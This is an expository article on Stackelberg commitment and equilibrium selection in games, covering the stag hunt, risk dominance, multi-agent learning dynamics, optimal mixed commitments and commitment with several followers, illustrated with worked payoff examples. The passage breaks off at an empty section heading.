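# Stackelberg commitment and equilibrium selection among learning agents

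## Games with several equilibria and agents that learn

In game theory, an agent makes a Stackelberg commitment when it fixes its policy first, lets the others see it, and gives up the option of revising it after they respond. Equilibrium selection is the process or rule that determines which stable outcome a group reaches when several are possible. An agent that commits changes what the others have reason to do, and so may change which outcome the group reaches. Economists developed both ideas for firms and for people who reason about their decisions. Computer scientists have since applied them to programs that learn their behaviour by trial and error, for which the path of learning matters as well as the payoffs.

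### Games, best responses and equilibria

*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) sets out the standard treatment. A finite game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a finite list of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of choices. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A pure strategy is one definite choice, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player may actually randomize, or the probabilities may describe someone else's uncertainty about what the player will do.

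A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In symbols, a set of strategies s is a Nash equilibrium if u_i(s) ≥ u_i(t_i, s_−i) for every player i and every alternative strategy t_i, where u_i(s) is player i's expected payoff when the players use s, and u_i(t_i, s_−i) is i's expected payoff when i alone switches to t_i.

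John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Some games have no equilibrium without them. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever faces they show, one player would rather have shown the other face, so the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability.

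Nash's theorem guarantees one equilibrium and does nothing to rule out several. The stag hunt is the usual example. Two hunters decide separately whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives it these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

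| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

Hunting hare always yields 3, while hunting stag yields 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 1 if the partner hunts hare. Each hunter's best response is therefore to match the partner, so both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A hunter who expects the partner to hunt stag with probability p has an expected payoff of 4p + (1 − p) from stag and 3 from hare, and these are equal at p = 2/3. When both hunters choose stag with that probability, neither can do better by changing strategy, and each earns 3 on average.

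The well-known argument for Nash equilibrium doesn't settle which of these a rational hunter should play. The argument is that if everybody knows a theory of rational play and it recommends anything other than a Nash equilibrium, somebody gains by ignoring it. As van Damme points out, this assumes that the theory recommends exactly one thing, and with several equilibria it is unclear where a unique recommendation could come from. In the stag hunt, I should hunt stag if I expect you to, and you should if you expect me to, but reasoning about each other's expectations never gives either of us a reason to start.

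### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten tried to establish rational criteria that select a single equilibrium in any noncooperative game. Two of their concepts are now widely used.

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for every player. Stag payoff-dominates hare because it gives each hunter 4 instead of 3. Risk dominance instead compares how much a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A hunter who abandons the stag while the partner stays loses 4 − 3 = 1. A hunter who leaves the hare for a stag that the partner is not hunting loses 3 − 1 = 2. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare. Hare is risk-dominant because its product is larger. In a symmetric game of this size, an easier test is to compare expected payoffs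 when a hunter gives each of the partner's choices a probability of one half. Stag is then worth 2.5 and hare 3, so hare is again the better choice.

Whether the two criteria conflict depends on the payoffs. If the lone stag hunter's payoff rises from 1 to 2.5, the confidence needed to hunt stag drops from two thirds to one third. Stag is then both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, although both players hunting hare is still an equilibrium.

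People do not reliably follow either criterion. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment on a two-by-two coordination game in which one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, yet only half of the subjects chose the strategy for that equilibrium. This is only one game, but it is enough to show that the criteria are not laws of behaviour. They are better read as proposals about what rational players ought to do, though risk dominance also helps describe certain kinds of learning, as discussed below.

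The analysis so far assumes that players choose independently. A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is a probability distribution over combinations of choices. If a mediator draws a combination from it and privately tells each player their own part, no player expects to gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case, but correlating the players' choices can raise their total payoff. In a game of chicken that Garrido-Merchán works through, the best correlated equilibrium gives the two players a total payoff of 10.5, compared with 9.33 for the best Nash equilibrium.

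### From choosing to learning

A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, without first solving the game. The policy is the rule that maps the agent's observations to an action or to a probability for each action. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in the same environment.

The standard model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It has a set of states, and each agent has a set of actions. At each step all the agents act, the current state and their joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Each agent aims for a high total reward over time, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1. With a single agent, this is the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning, and with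 a single state, it is one game played repeatedly. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, stress that a strategy in a Markov game is a whole policy rather than a single action. If two hunters roam a grid for a hundred steps, "hunting stag" is a policy for moving around the grid, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither hunter gains by switching alone.

The simplest way to train such agents is independent learning, in which each one runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. This would be sound if the others' policies were fixed, but they are learning too, so the environment keeps changing. In the stag hunt, for example, hunting stag is worth 3.7 against a partner who hunts stag nine times in ten. If the partner's rate falls to one half, hunting stag is worth 2.5 and hare becomes the better choice, even though the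 game itself has not changed. The value a learning algorithm is trying to estimate therefore keeps shifting, and its stored experience comes from a joint policy the agents no longer follow.

A popular compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a shared component (typically a critic, which estimates how good actions are) has access to all the agents' observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. This helps because the critic no longer has to average over what the other agents might be doing. However, Garrido-Merchán notes that the joint policy is still changing while the critic learns about it.

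Giving the agents identical interests does not remove the selection problem either. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents always receive the same payoff and each has three actions. Each gets 10 if both play the first action, 6 if both play the second and 4 if both play the third. If one plays the first and the other the second, each gets −20, and any other mismatch gives them 0. A central controller that chooses both actions picks the first for each agent. But if an independent learner's partner is still exploring and tries each action a third of the time, the learner's average payoff is −3.33 from the first action, −4.67 from the second and 1.33 from the third. Two learners that act on these estimates both choose the third action and get 4. These averages are calculated, not taken from a training run, and a pair whose exploration happened to favour the first action could avoid this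 outcome. Remedies such as starting with optimistic estimates or discarding the worst outcomes seen so far work by changing how the estimates compare.

### How the starting point decides the equilibrium

The role of the starting point is easy to see in fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules. Each agent counts the other's past actions, treats their frequencies as a forecast, and plays a best response to it. The counts start with some imaginary past rounds, which represent the agent's initial belief.

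In the stag hunt above, the outcome depends on how the hunters' forecasts compare with the threshold of two thirds. If both start above it, both hunt stag, each sees the other do so, and their forecasts rise, so they keep hunting stag. If both start below it, the same process keeps them hunting hare. They can also start on opposite sides of it. Suppose each hunter begins with ten imaginary rounds, and the first remembers the other hunting stag in eight of them, while the second remembers only five. The first hunts stag and the second hare, so the first's forecast falls with each round and the second's rises. After three rounds (supposing that the first sticks with stag when indifferent), both forecasts are 8 stags in 13, or 0.62. That is below the threshold, so both hunt hare from then on. With the same payoffs and the same rule, a pair with slightly more hopeful starting forecasts would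 have ended up hunting stag.

The set of starting points that lead to a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction, and the payoffs determine its size. If the two initial forecasts are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, both are above two thirds one time in nine and both are below it four times in nine. The better equilibrium is easier to reach in some other games. Garrido-Merchán runs fictitious play on a game that pays both agents 3 for matching on the first action, 1 for matching on the second and 0 otherwise. The threshold in this game is one quarter, and agents that began at 0.49, leaning slightly towards the worse action, played the better one from the first step.

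Learning agents do not always settle on fixed actions. In matching pennies, agents that use fictitious play keep switching actions forever, and only the long-run frequencies of their actions approach the equilibrium.

With persistent noise, however, an agent's occasional mistake can move the pair from one basin to the other. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time revises its action, and better-paying actions are more likely but never certain to be chosen. For the stag hunt, Garrido-Merchán computes how much time such a pair spends at each outcome over the very long run. With a lot of noise, it spends 26% of its time at stag and 43% at hare. With moderate noise, it spends 11.5% at stag and 85% at hare, and with very little noise it is at hare 99.995% of the time. So the rule selects hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is worth 3, and more training makes that result firmer. *Aspiration-based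 Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) raises the concern that hare may also prevail in the long run under another family of noisy learning rules.

These results describe the limit, though, which learning can take a long time to approach. When mistakes are rare, agents rarely escape a basin, so a training run of ordinary length may end in the basin where it started.

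Recent experiments show that other factors can also affect which equilibrium agents reach. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the agents play a multi-step stag hunt, and a parameter controls how risk-averse they are. The less risk-averse pairs converged on stag, with team returns near 60, and the most risk-averse on hare, with returns near 20. When the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply. The paper calls hare the risk-dominant outcome, but with its payoffs (4 each for stag, 2 for hare, 0 for a lone stag hunter) the products of the losses are equal, at least in the one-shot game. Risk dominance therefore does not separate the two outcomes, so the agents' attitude to risk could determine which one they reached. *Noncooperative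 Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) uses a stag hunt with the same threshold of one half and pairs different kinds of learner, some of them modelled on the way people overweight losses. Most pairings ended at stag, but others ended at hare or at the mixed equilibrium. Neither result contradicts the log-linear calculation, which concerns one learning rule in a game where hare has a clear advantage.

### Moving first

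If small differences in belief can decide the outcome, an agent that could settle the others' beliefs would have considerable power. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a version of this in 1934, in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (Market Structure and Equilibrium). Two firms sell the same good, and the price falls as their total output rises. One firm, the leader, sets its output first. The follower sees that output and then sets its own. If the leader produces a lot, the follower does better by producing less. The leader would then like to cut back too, and the strategy is profitable precisely because it can't. In a common textbook version with identical firms, each earns about 1.78 million when they choose simultaneously. When one firm leads, it earns 2 million and the follower earns 1 million.

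In Stackelberg's model, the leader's commitment shifts the market away from the simultaneous outcome. In a game with several equilibria, commitment can also determine which one is played. Gerstgrasser and Parkes use the example of two friends who want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 if they eat together at their own favourite, 1 if they eat together at the other's, and 0 if they eat apart. Meeting at either restaurant is a Nash equilibrium. But if one friend can commit irrevocably to a restaurant first, the other's only best response is to go there too. The leader therefore picks their own favourite and gets 2, and this is the only Stackelberg equilibrium (the leader's best commitment together with the response to it). With more than one follower, the leader's choice leaves the followers with a game among themselves, which may again have several equilibria.

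It is easy to confuse whether a commitment changes the followers' behavior, whether it leads them to a better equilibrium, and whether the leader gains. A hunter who visibly commits to stag achieves all three if the partner would otherwise have hunted hare. Stackelberg's leader changes the follower's behavior and gains, but at the follower's expense. A hunter who commits to hare when the partner was ready to hunt stag changes the partner's behavior just as effectively, but leaves both one point worse off.

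## Commitment by one leader to one follower

The hunter who commits to stag and the friend who commits to a restaurant each select one of several equilibria. But commitment can benefit a leader even in a game with only one equilibrium, because the leader can bind itself to a policy that it would abandon if it could. How much the leader gains depends on details that don't appear in the hunting example, such as whether the leader may randomise and how the follower chooses between responses that give it equal payoffs.

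### The definition

Let x be the leader's policy and y the follower's, and let u_L(x, y) and u_F(x, y) be their expected payoffs. Once the leader has fixed x, the follower only has to choose a y that maximizes u_F(x, y). Let BR(x) be the set of these best responses.

A pair (x, y) is a Stackelberg equilibrium if y belongs to BR(x) and no other commitment would guarantee the leader a higher payoff. In *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium*, Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2018) formalize the second condition by requiring that, for every alternative commitment x′, some best response y′ in BR(x′) satisfies u_L(x, y) ≥ u_L(x′, y′). They require only one such y′ because the follower may have several best responses to x′, which may give the leader very different payoffs.

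A player in a Nash equilibrium takes the other player's policy as given, whereas a Stackelberg leader knows that the follower will respond to whatever policy the leader commits to. The leader's policy therefore need not be a best response to the follower's policy. Often it isn't, and the leader would switch if it were free to.

### A leader that gives up its better action

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, work through a small game that they take from a 2010 paper by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer. The leader chooses the top or bottom row (T or B), the follower chooses the left or right column (L or R), and the leader's payoff comes first:

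| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T gives the leader one more than B whatever the follower does. If the two choose simultaneously, the leader plays T, and a follower that works this out plays L to get 1 instead of 0. (T, L) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 2 and the follower 1. Both would prefer (B, R), but they can't reach it because a leader that expected R would play T and get 4.

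If the leader commits to B, the follower gets 0 from L and 2 from R, so it plays R and the leader gets 3. The leader gains by giving up an action that was better for it whatever the follower did. The follower is also better off, as Mishra and colleagues point out.

### Announcements, first moves and threats

Nothing changes if the leader only announces that it will play B. If the follower believed this and played R, the leader would do better by playing T. The follower can see that, so it stays with L. An announcement is more likely to work in the stag hunt, where a hunter wants to do what it announced if its partner believes it. In this game the leader still has a reason to play T, so the announcement works only if something binds the leader to B.

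Moving first is closer to commitment, provided that the follower sees the move and the leader can't take it back. A leader that visibly plays B before the follower chooses gets 3, as if it had committed to B. If the follower can't see the move, it still plays L and the leader gets only 1. A visible first move must also be a definite action, whereas a leader that commits to a policy can reveal its probabilities without revealing which action was drawn. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) describes how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this arrangement in their founding work on game theory, letting the second player know the first player's mixed strategy but not the action it would produce. Similarly, an intruder who watches a security patrol for a month can learn how often the guards visit each gate but not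 where they will be tonight. *Leadership in singleton congestion games* reports that such models have had many practical successes in security.

A threat is the part of a policy that specifies what the leader will do if the follower does something unwelcome, so it needs a game in which the leader moves after the follower. Suppose a shop earns 5 and a possible rival earns 1 if the rival stays out of the market. If the rival enters, they can share the market for 2 each or fight a price war that leaves both with 0. The shop threatens a price war. A rival that believes the threat stays out, but if it did enter, the shop would rather share. It is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium for the rival to stay out and the shop to plan to fight if the rival enters, since the shop never has to act on the threat. Marchesi and colleagues treat this as the familiar weakness of Nash equilibrium in games with several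 moves. If the shop is committed and really can't avoid fighting, the rival compares 0 with 1 and stays out. However, a rival that enters by mistake still sets off the price war. Marchesi and colleagues mainly set out to define a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the leader's policy remains optimal even in situations that only an error could bring about.

A leader can commit to rewards as well as punishments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders that can commit to paying the other player when particular outcomes occur. In the game above, suppose the leader stays free to choose its action but promises to pay the follower 1.1 if the outcome is T and R. The follower then does better with R whether the leader plays T (1.1 against 1) or B (2 against 0). If the follower plays R, the leader gets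 2.9 from T after the payment and 3 from B, so it plays B and never pays anything.

### Committing to a probability

A commitment to B gives the follower more incentive than it needs to play R, so the leader can play T some of the time without changing the follower's choice. If the leader commits to T with probability p, the follower expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, and it prefers R as long as p is below 2/3. While the follower plays R, the leader earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, so it gains from raising p until p reaches 2/3. Above that point, the follower switches to L and the leader earns 1 + p, which is at most 2.

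| Probability of T | Follower's response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | R | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.66 | R | 3.66 | 0.68 |
| 2/3 | R, if the follower settles the tie that way | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | L, if the follower settles the tie that way | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | L | 2 | 1 |

The leader's highest possible payoff, 3.67, depends on how the follower breaks a tie. At p = 2/3 the follower earns 0.67 from either response. If it chooses L, the leader gets 1.67, which is less than it would get without committing. In practice the leader can avoid this risk by lowering p slightly. At p = 0.66, R is strictly better for the follower, and the leader gives up less than a hundredth of a point.

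Game theorists handle the tie with two versions of the equilibrium. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (x, y), the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so u_L(x, y) ≥ u_L(x′, y′) for every commitment x′ and every best response y′ to it. In this game, the leader then plays T with probability 2/3, the follower plays R, and the Stackelberg value is 3.67. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader, who picks the commitment that maximises its payoff under the follower's least favourable best response. This game has no weak equilibrium, because the leader's payoff under this rule rises as p approaches 2/3 from below, then drops by two points at 2/3. For any p below 2/3, a slightly higher p gives the leader a higher payoff.

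The strong version assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. This assumption is usually harmless, because the leader can give up a small amount of payoff to make the response it wants strictly best for the follower. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in games without special coincidences among the payoffs.

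When payoffs coincide like this, tie-breaking can matter a great deal. In another game with the same four outcomes, the follower earns 1 at (T, L) and nothing elsewhere, while the leader earns 2 at (T, L), 5 at (B, R) and nothing elsewhere. If the leader commits to B, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 5 if the follower plays R and 0 if it plays L. The leader can't induce R by committing to a mixture, because any chance of T makes L strictly better for the follower. A leader that trusts the follower to play R commits to B and expects 5, while one that doesn't commits to T and gets 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis treat the lower figure as the value of commitment because the leader can secure it against any follower that maximises its own payoff. That seems the safer convention when nobody knows how the follower breaks ties.

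### Why a leader that can randomise does not lose

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its Nash payoffs in the simultaneous game. The idea behind the proof is short. Take any Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*) and let the leader commit to x\*. By the definition of Nash equilibrium, y\* is already a best response to x\*. If y\* is a single action and the follower plays it, the leader earns its equilibrium payoff. If y\* is a mixture, then every action in the mixture is a best response, and the leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over those actions. At least one of them pays the leader that average or more, and a follower that breaks ties in the leader's favour will choose one at least that good. So committing to x\* costs the leader nothing, and the best commitment can only be better.

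A similar argument covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a joint outcome and tells each player its own part. Each recommendation the follower might receive implies certain probabilities for the leader's action, and the recommended action is a best response to those probabilities. The leader's overall payoff is an average across the recommendations, so at least one of them gives it that payoff or more. The leader can commit to the probabilities implied by the recommendation that is best for it, without a mediator.

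When ties make the leader's payoff uncertain, the comparison is between the worst payoffs with and without commitment, and between the best. In the modified game above, the leader's payoffs from commitment range from 2 to 5, and its payoffs across the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game range from about 1.43 to 5. The leader's worst payoff under commitment is higher than its worst Nash equilibrium payoff, but a leader who commits can still get less than it would in the best Nash equilibrium.

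The proof requires that the leader can commit to x\*, which may be a mixture. A leader that can't commit to a mixture may do worse than in equilibrium, as matching pennies shows. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and the leader wins if the coins match. Each player expects 0 in equilibrium. If the leader has to commit to heads or tails, the follower shows the other face and the leader gets −1. If the leader can commit to an even chance of each and conceal the result, it expects 0 whatever the follower does. The argument still works for a leader restricted to definite actions if it plays one in the equilibrium, because it can commit to that action and earn at least as much (again with ties in its favour). If the leader randomises in every equilibrium, committing to a definite action may leave it worse off, as here, or better off. For example, an inspector who commits to checking every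 time may do better than in an equilibrium with occasional checks and some cheating, provided that checking lowers the inspector's payoff much less than cheating does.

Leonardos and Melolidakis show that if the leader's best commitment in a non-degenerate game is a single action, then that action and the follower's response to it form a Nash equilibrium. A game is non-degenerate if no policy has more pure best responses than it has actions with positive probability, so the follower has a unique best response to any single action. If the leader committed to one action but would earn more by playing another against that response, it could shift a tiny amount of probability to the other action without changing what the follower does. This would increase its payoff, so the original commitment was not the best one. The leader in the Letchford-Conitzer game moves from B to the mixture in this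 way.

In the stag hunt and the game of two friends choosing a restaurant, the leader's best commitment is a single action. The leader gets no more than it would in its favourite equilibrium, and gains only by making sure that equilibrium is played. The gain can still be large, because the restaurant game also has a mixed equilibrium in which the friends often miss each other and each expects only 0.67, compared with 2 for a friend who commits. The Letchford-Conitzer game has only one equilibrium. The leader does better than that by bringing about an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and by the theorem its best commitment must involve randomising.

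These results all assume a single follower. Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

### Finding the best commitment

The edge is easy to find by hand when each player has two actions. *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*, by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2006), gives a general method. The leader has infinitely many mixed policies, but the follower has only finitely many actions, and at least one of them is a best response to any fixed policy. So for each follower action, the method finds the leader's best policy among those to which that action is a best response.

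For a follower action j, this means choosing the probabilities x_i of the leader's actions to

maximise Σ_i x_i u_L(i, j)

subject to Σ_i x_i u_F(i, j) ≥ Σ_i x_i u_F(i, k) for every follower action k, with every x_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i x_i = 1.

The objective and the constraints are all linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently even with many variables. If no policy makes j a best response, the programme has no solution and the leader discards it. The leader adopts the policy that gives it the highest payoff among the remaining solutions.

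The Letchford-Conitzer game requires two programmes, one for each follower action. Let p be the probability that the leader plays T. For L, the leader maximises 1 + p subject to p ≥ 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3, and gets a payoff of 2 at p = 1. For R, the leader maximises 3 + p subject to 2(1 − p) ≥ p, or p ≤ 2/3, and gets a payoff of 3.67 at p = 2/3. The second payoff is larger, so the leader commits to playing T two thirds of the time.

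The "≥" in the constraint gives the strong equilibrium, because it lets the solver choose a policy that leaves the follower indifferent and assume that the follower takes action j. A cautious leader can require a margin instead. If R has to beat L by at least 0.03, the constraint becomes 2(1 − p) ≥ p + 0.03, the best p falls to about 0.657 and the leader's payoff falls by 0.01. In this game, protecting against a slightly unreliable follower reduces the leader's payoff only slightly, by a third of a point for each point of margin.

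The method is fast when the game can be written out as a table. The table for a game with many moves and hidden information grows exponentially with the game's length. Marchesi and colleagues cite a proof that finding a Stackelberg equilibrium in such games is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### When commitment adds nothing

In a zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, whatever one player wins the other loses. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if both players may use mixed strategies, it makes no difference which of them reveals its strategy first. A follower that maximizes its own payoff also minimizes the leader's, so the leader does best by choosing the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff, as it already does in any Nash equilibrium.

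Leonardos and Melolidakis show that the same holds in a somewhat wider class, the weakly unilaterally competitive games. In these, a player who gains by switching strategy alone never makes the other better off, and a switch that leaves the player's own payoff unchanged leaves the other's unchanged too. They also find that the result fails for several other families proposed as generalisations of zero-sum games, so a leader can gain in some of those games.

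In a Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields. In the lottery version, a player's share of each battlefield's value equals its share of the spending there, and the players may value the battlefields differently. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025) let one player commit to a division of its budget before the other chooses. They don't consider randomised divisions, but this doesn't cause the leader the problem it has in matching pennies, because the lottery version always has a Nash equilibrium without randomising.

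They prove that the Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium in exactly two cases. In the first, the leader's valuation of each battlefield is the same multiple of the follower's. One player's gain is then the other's loss up to a change of scale, so this case repeats the zero-sum result. In the second, the battlefields fall into two groups with different multiples, and the ratio of the players' budgets equals a threshold that depends on the valuations.

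In their example, the leader values two battlefields at 1 and 5, and the follower values them at 1 and 0.5. The payoff formula puts the threshold at a leader's budget about 1.7 times the follower's. At that ratio, a small shift of the leader's money from one battlefield to the other leaves the follower's best division unchanged, so the leader has no reaction to exploit. At any other ratio, the follower does react, and the leader can benefit from this. Because the threshold is a single ratio, commitment nearly always helps the leader in this family of games when the players disagree about values.

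Commitment may not help the leader much, though. In the simultaneous game, a player can always copy its opponent's proportions, which gives it a share of every battlefield equal to its share of the total budget. This sets a minimum for its Nash payoff, and since no player can win more than all the battlefields, Liu and colleagues can bound the benefit of leading. A leader with twice the follower's budget can improve its payoff by at most a half, and in the example it improves by about 0.5%, from 4.889 to 4.915. With half the follower's budget, its payoff rises from 2.161 to 2.458, or nearly 14%. They also construct extreme cases in which the leader's budget is tiny compared with the follower's and the proportional gain grows without limit. So a player with few resources may gain the most from committing, relative to its Nash payoff.

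### Who pays for the leader's gain

Because the leader chooses its commitment for its own benefit, commitment can raise or lower the follower's payoff. In the Letchford-Conitzer game, the follower gets 1 in the Nash equilibrium without commitment, 2 when the leader commits to B, 1 under an even mixture, and 0.67 under the leader's optimal mixture. The two players' combined payoff is 3 in the Nash equilibrium, 5 under B, and 4.33 under the optimal mixture. When the leader moves from B to the optimal mixture, it gains 0.67 and the follower loses 1.33.

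Because the follower sees the leader's policy and responds to it, it can never get less than its security level, the most it could guarantee itself against any opponent. In this game that level is 0.67, which is exactly what the follower gets under the leader's best commitment. The leader lowers the follower's payoff only as a side effect of raising its own. It earns more the more often it plays T, and it has to stop only at the point where the follower would lose nothing by switching.

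In the Blotto example, the same two players with the same valuations can end up on either side of this, depending only on their budgets. The figures below come from Liu and colleagues:

| Leader's budget relative to follower's | Leader, Nash | Leader, committed | Follower, Nash | Follower, committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.161 | 2.458 | 1.223 | 1.079 |
| 2 | 4.889 | 4.915 | 0.611 | 0.657 |

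The richer leader commits more of its budget to the second battlefield, which it values at 5. The follower places little value on that battlefield, so it puts a little more into the first, where the leader has pulled back, and both gain. The poorer leader does the reverse. As a decoy, it raises its spending on the first battlefield, which it values little, from 0.025 to 0.136. The follower moves money there to defend it, and its spending on the second battlefield drops from 0.660 to 0.441. The follower does worse even though it is responding as well as it can.

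The follower can also gain more than the leader. In the usual version of the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, except that the lower claimant gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2. Each wants to undercut the other by one, and in the only Nash equilibrium both claim 2. If the leader commits to 100, the follower's best response is 99, which gives the leader 97 and the follower 101. The leader can do better by randomising, and Leonardos and Melolidakis find that under the optimal commitment both players earn the same amount, very close to their best joint outcome. They also note that people in experiments behave much more as they would under this commitment than as the Nash equilibrium predicts.

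In Stackelberg's own duopoly, by contrast, the leader gains at the follower's expense. Leonardos and Melolidakis give necessary and sufficient conditions for the follower to end up worse off than in every Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The linear programmes maximise u_L and use u_F only to predict the follower's response, so a leader that wants the follower to do well has to include that in its own payoffs or add it as a constraint. In the Letchford-Conitzer game, requiring the follower to earn at least its Nash payoff of 1 would change the best commitment from two thirds to an even mixture and lower the leader's payoff by 0.17.

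## Which equilibrium several followers reach

A single follower only has to find a best response to the leader's commitment, but two or more followers play a game among themselves. If that game has several equilibria, the leader again faces the selection problem of the stag hunt, this time after it has committed.

Von Stengel and Zamir's two-player conclusions can fail when there are more players. In one example, three people each choose between two restaurants. Two of them are friends, who each get 1 if they eat at the same restaurant and 0 otherwise. The third person gets 1 if at least one of the friends is at their restaurant and 0 otherwise. If everyone chooses simultaneously, then in equilibrium the friends may both go to the first restaurant, both go to the second, or each toss a coin. In the first two equilibria, the third person joins the friends and gets 1. When the friends toss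 coins, at least one of them is at any given restaurant with probability 3/4, so the third person gets 0.75 on average, their lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium.

Suppose that the third person has to commit first. The friends don't care where the third person eats, so if the third person commits to one restaurant, they may both go to the other. The best protection against this is to commit to a coin toss, which guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.5. The leader's worst payoff from its best commitment is therefore below its worst Nash payoff, which never happens with one follower. It happens here because the leader has to commit before the friends have settled on a restaurant.

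### Joint or alone

Commitment can remove every equilibrium of the followers' game except one, or it can leave several in place but make one of them easier to reach. If the followers' game always has exactly one equilibrium, commitment can move it. A three-player game shows the difference between the first two effects.

Each of three players chooses "joint" or "alone". Joint pays 2 for each other player who also chooses it, for a total of 0, 2 or 4. Alone always pays h. Suppose nobody commits and a player expects each of the others to choose joint with probability p. Joint then pays 4p on average, which is more than h if p is above h/4. For any h between 0 and 4, all three choosing joint is an equilibrium, and so is all three choosing alone. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses joint with probability h/4.

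If one player commits to joint, each follower is sure of at least 2 from joining. A follower who expects the other to join with probability q gets 2 + 2q from joint, which beats h if q is above (h − 2)/2. The effect of the commitment therefore depends on h:

| h | Probability of joining needed from each other player, no commitment | Probability needed from the other follower, one player committed to joint | Followers' equilibria after the commitment |
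|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.375 | none | both join |
| 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | both join, both stay alone, or both mix |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | both join, both stay alone, or both mix |
| above 4 | no probability is enough | no probability is enough | both stay alone |

When h is below 2, the leader's participation makes joint the better choice for each follower, whatever the other does. Both followers join, and the equilibrium in which everybody stays alone disappears. When h is above 4, even full participation gives a lower payoff than staying alone, so the commitment changes only the leader's payoff.

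When h is between 2 and 4, both followers may still stay alone, because if each expects the other to do so, joint pays 2 and alone pays more. But the commitment lowers how likely each must think the other is to join before joining too, from h/4 to (h − 2)/2. At h = 2.5, a follower who thinks the other is 40% likely to join would stay alone without the commitment and join with it. At h = 3, the same follower stays alone in both cases. The commitment helps only if the followers' expectations are between the new threshold and the old one.

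Commitment can also change where noisy learning ends up. Under log-linear learning with very little noise, players in this game spend almost all their time at the outcome with the highest score, where an outcome scores 2 for each pair of players who both choose joint and h for each player who stays alone. At h = 2.5 and with no commitment, the score is 6 if all three join and 7.5 if all three stay alone, so they end up alone. If one player is committed to joint, the score is still 6 if both followers join but only 5 if both stay alone, so they end up joining. Commitment reverses the outcome in this way for every h between 2 and 3. Above 3, the followers still end up alone in the long run, even though the commitment has lowered the threshold.

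The commitment can leave the leader worse off, even though it makes joint play easier to reach. At h = 3, the leader gets 4 if both followers join and 0 if both stay alone, whereas it would have got 3 by staying alone itself.

### Optimistic and pessimistic leaders

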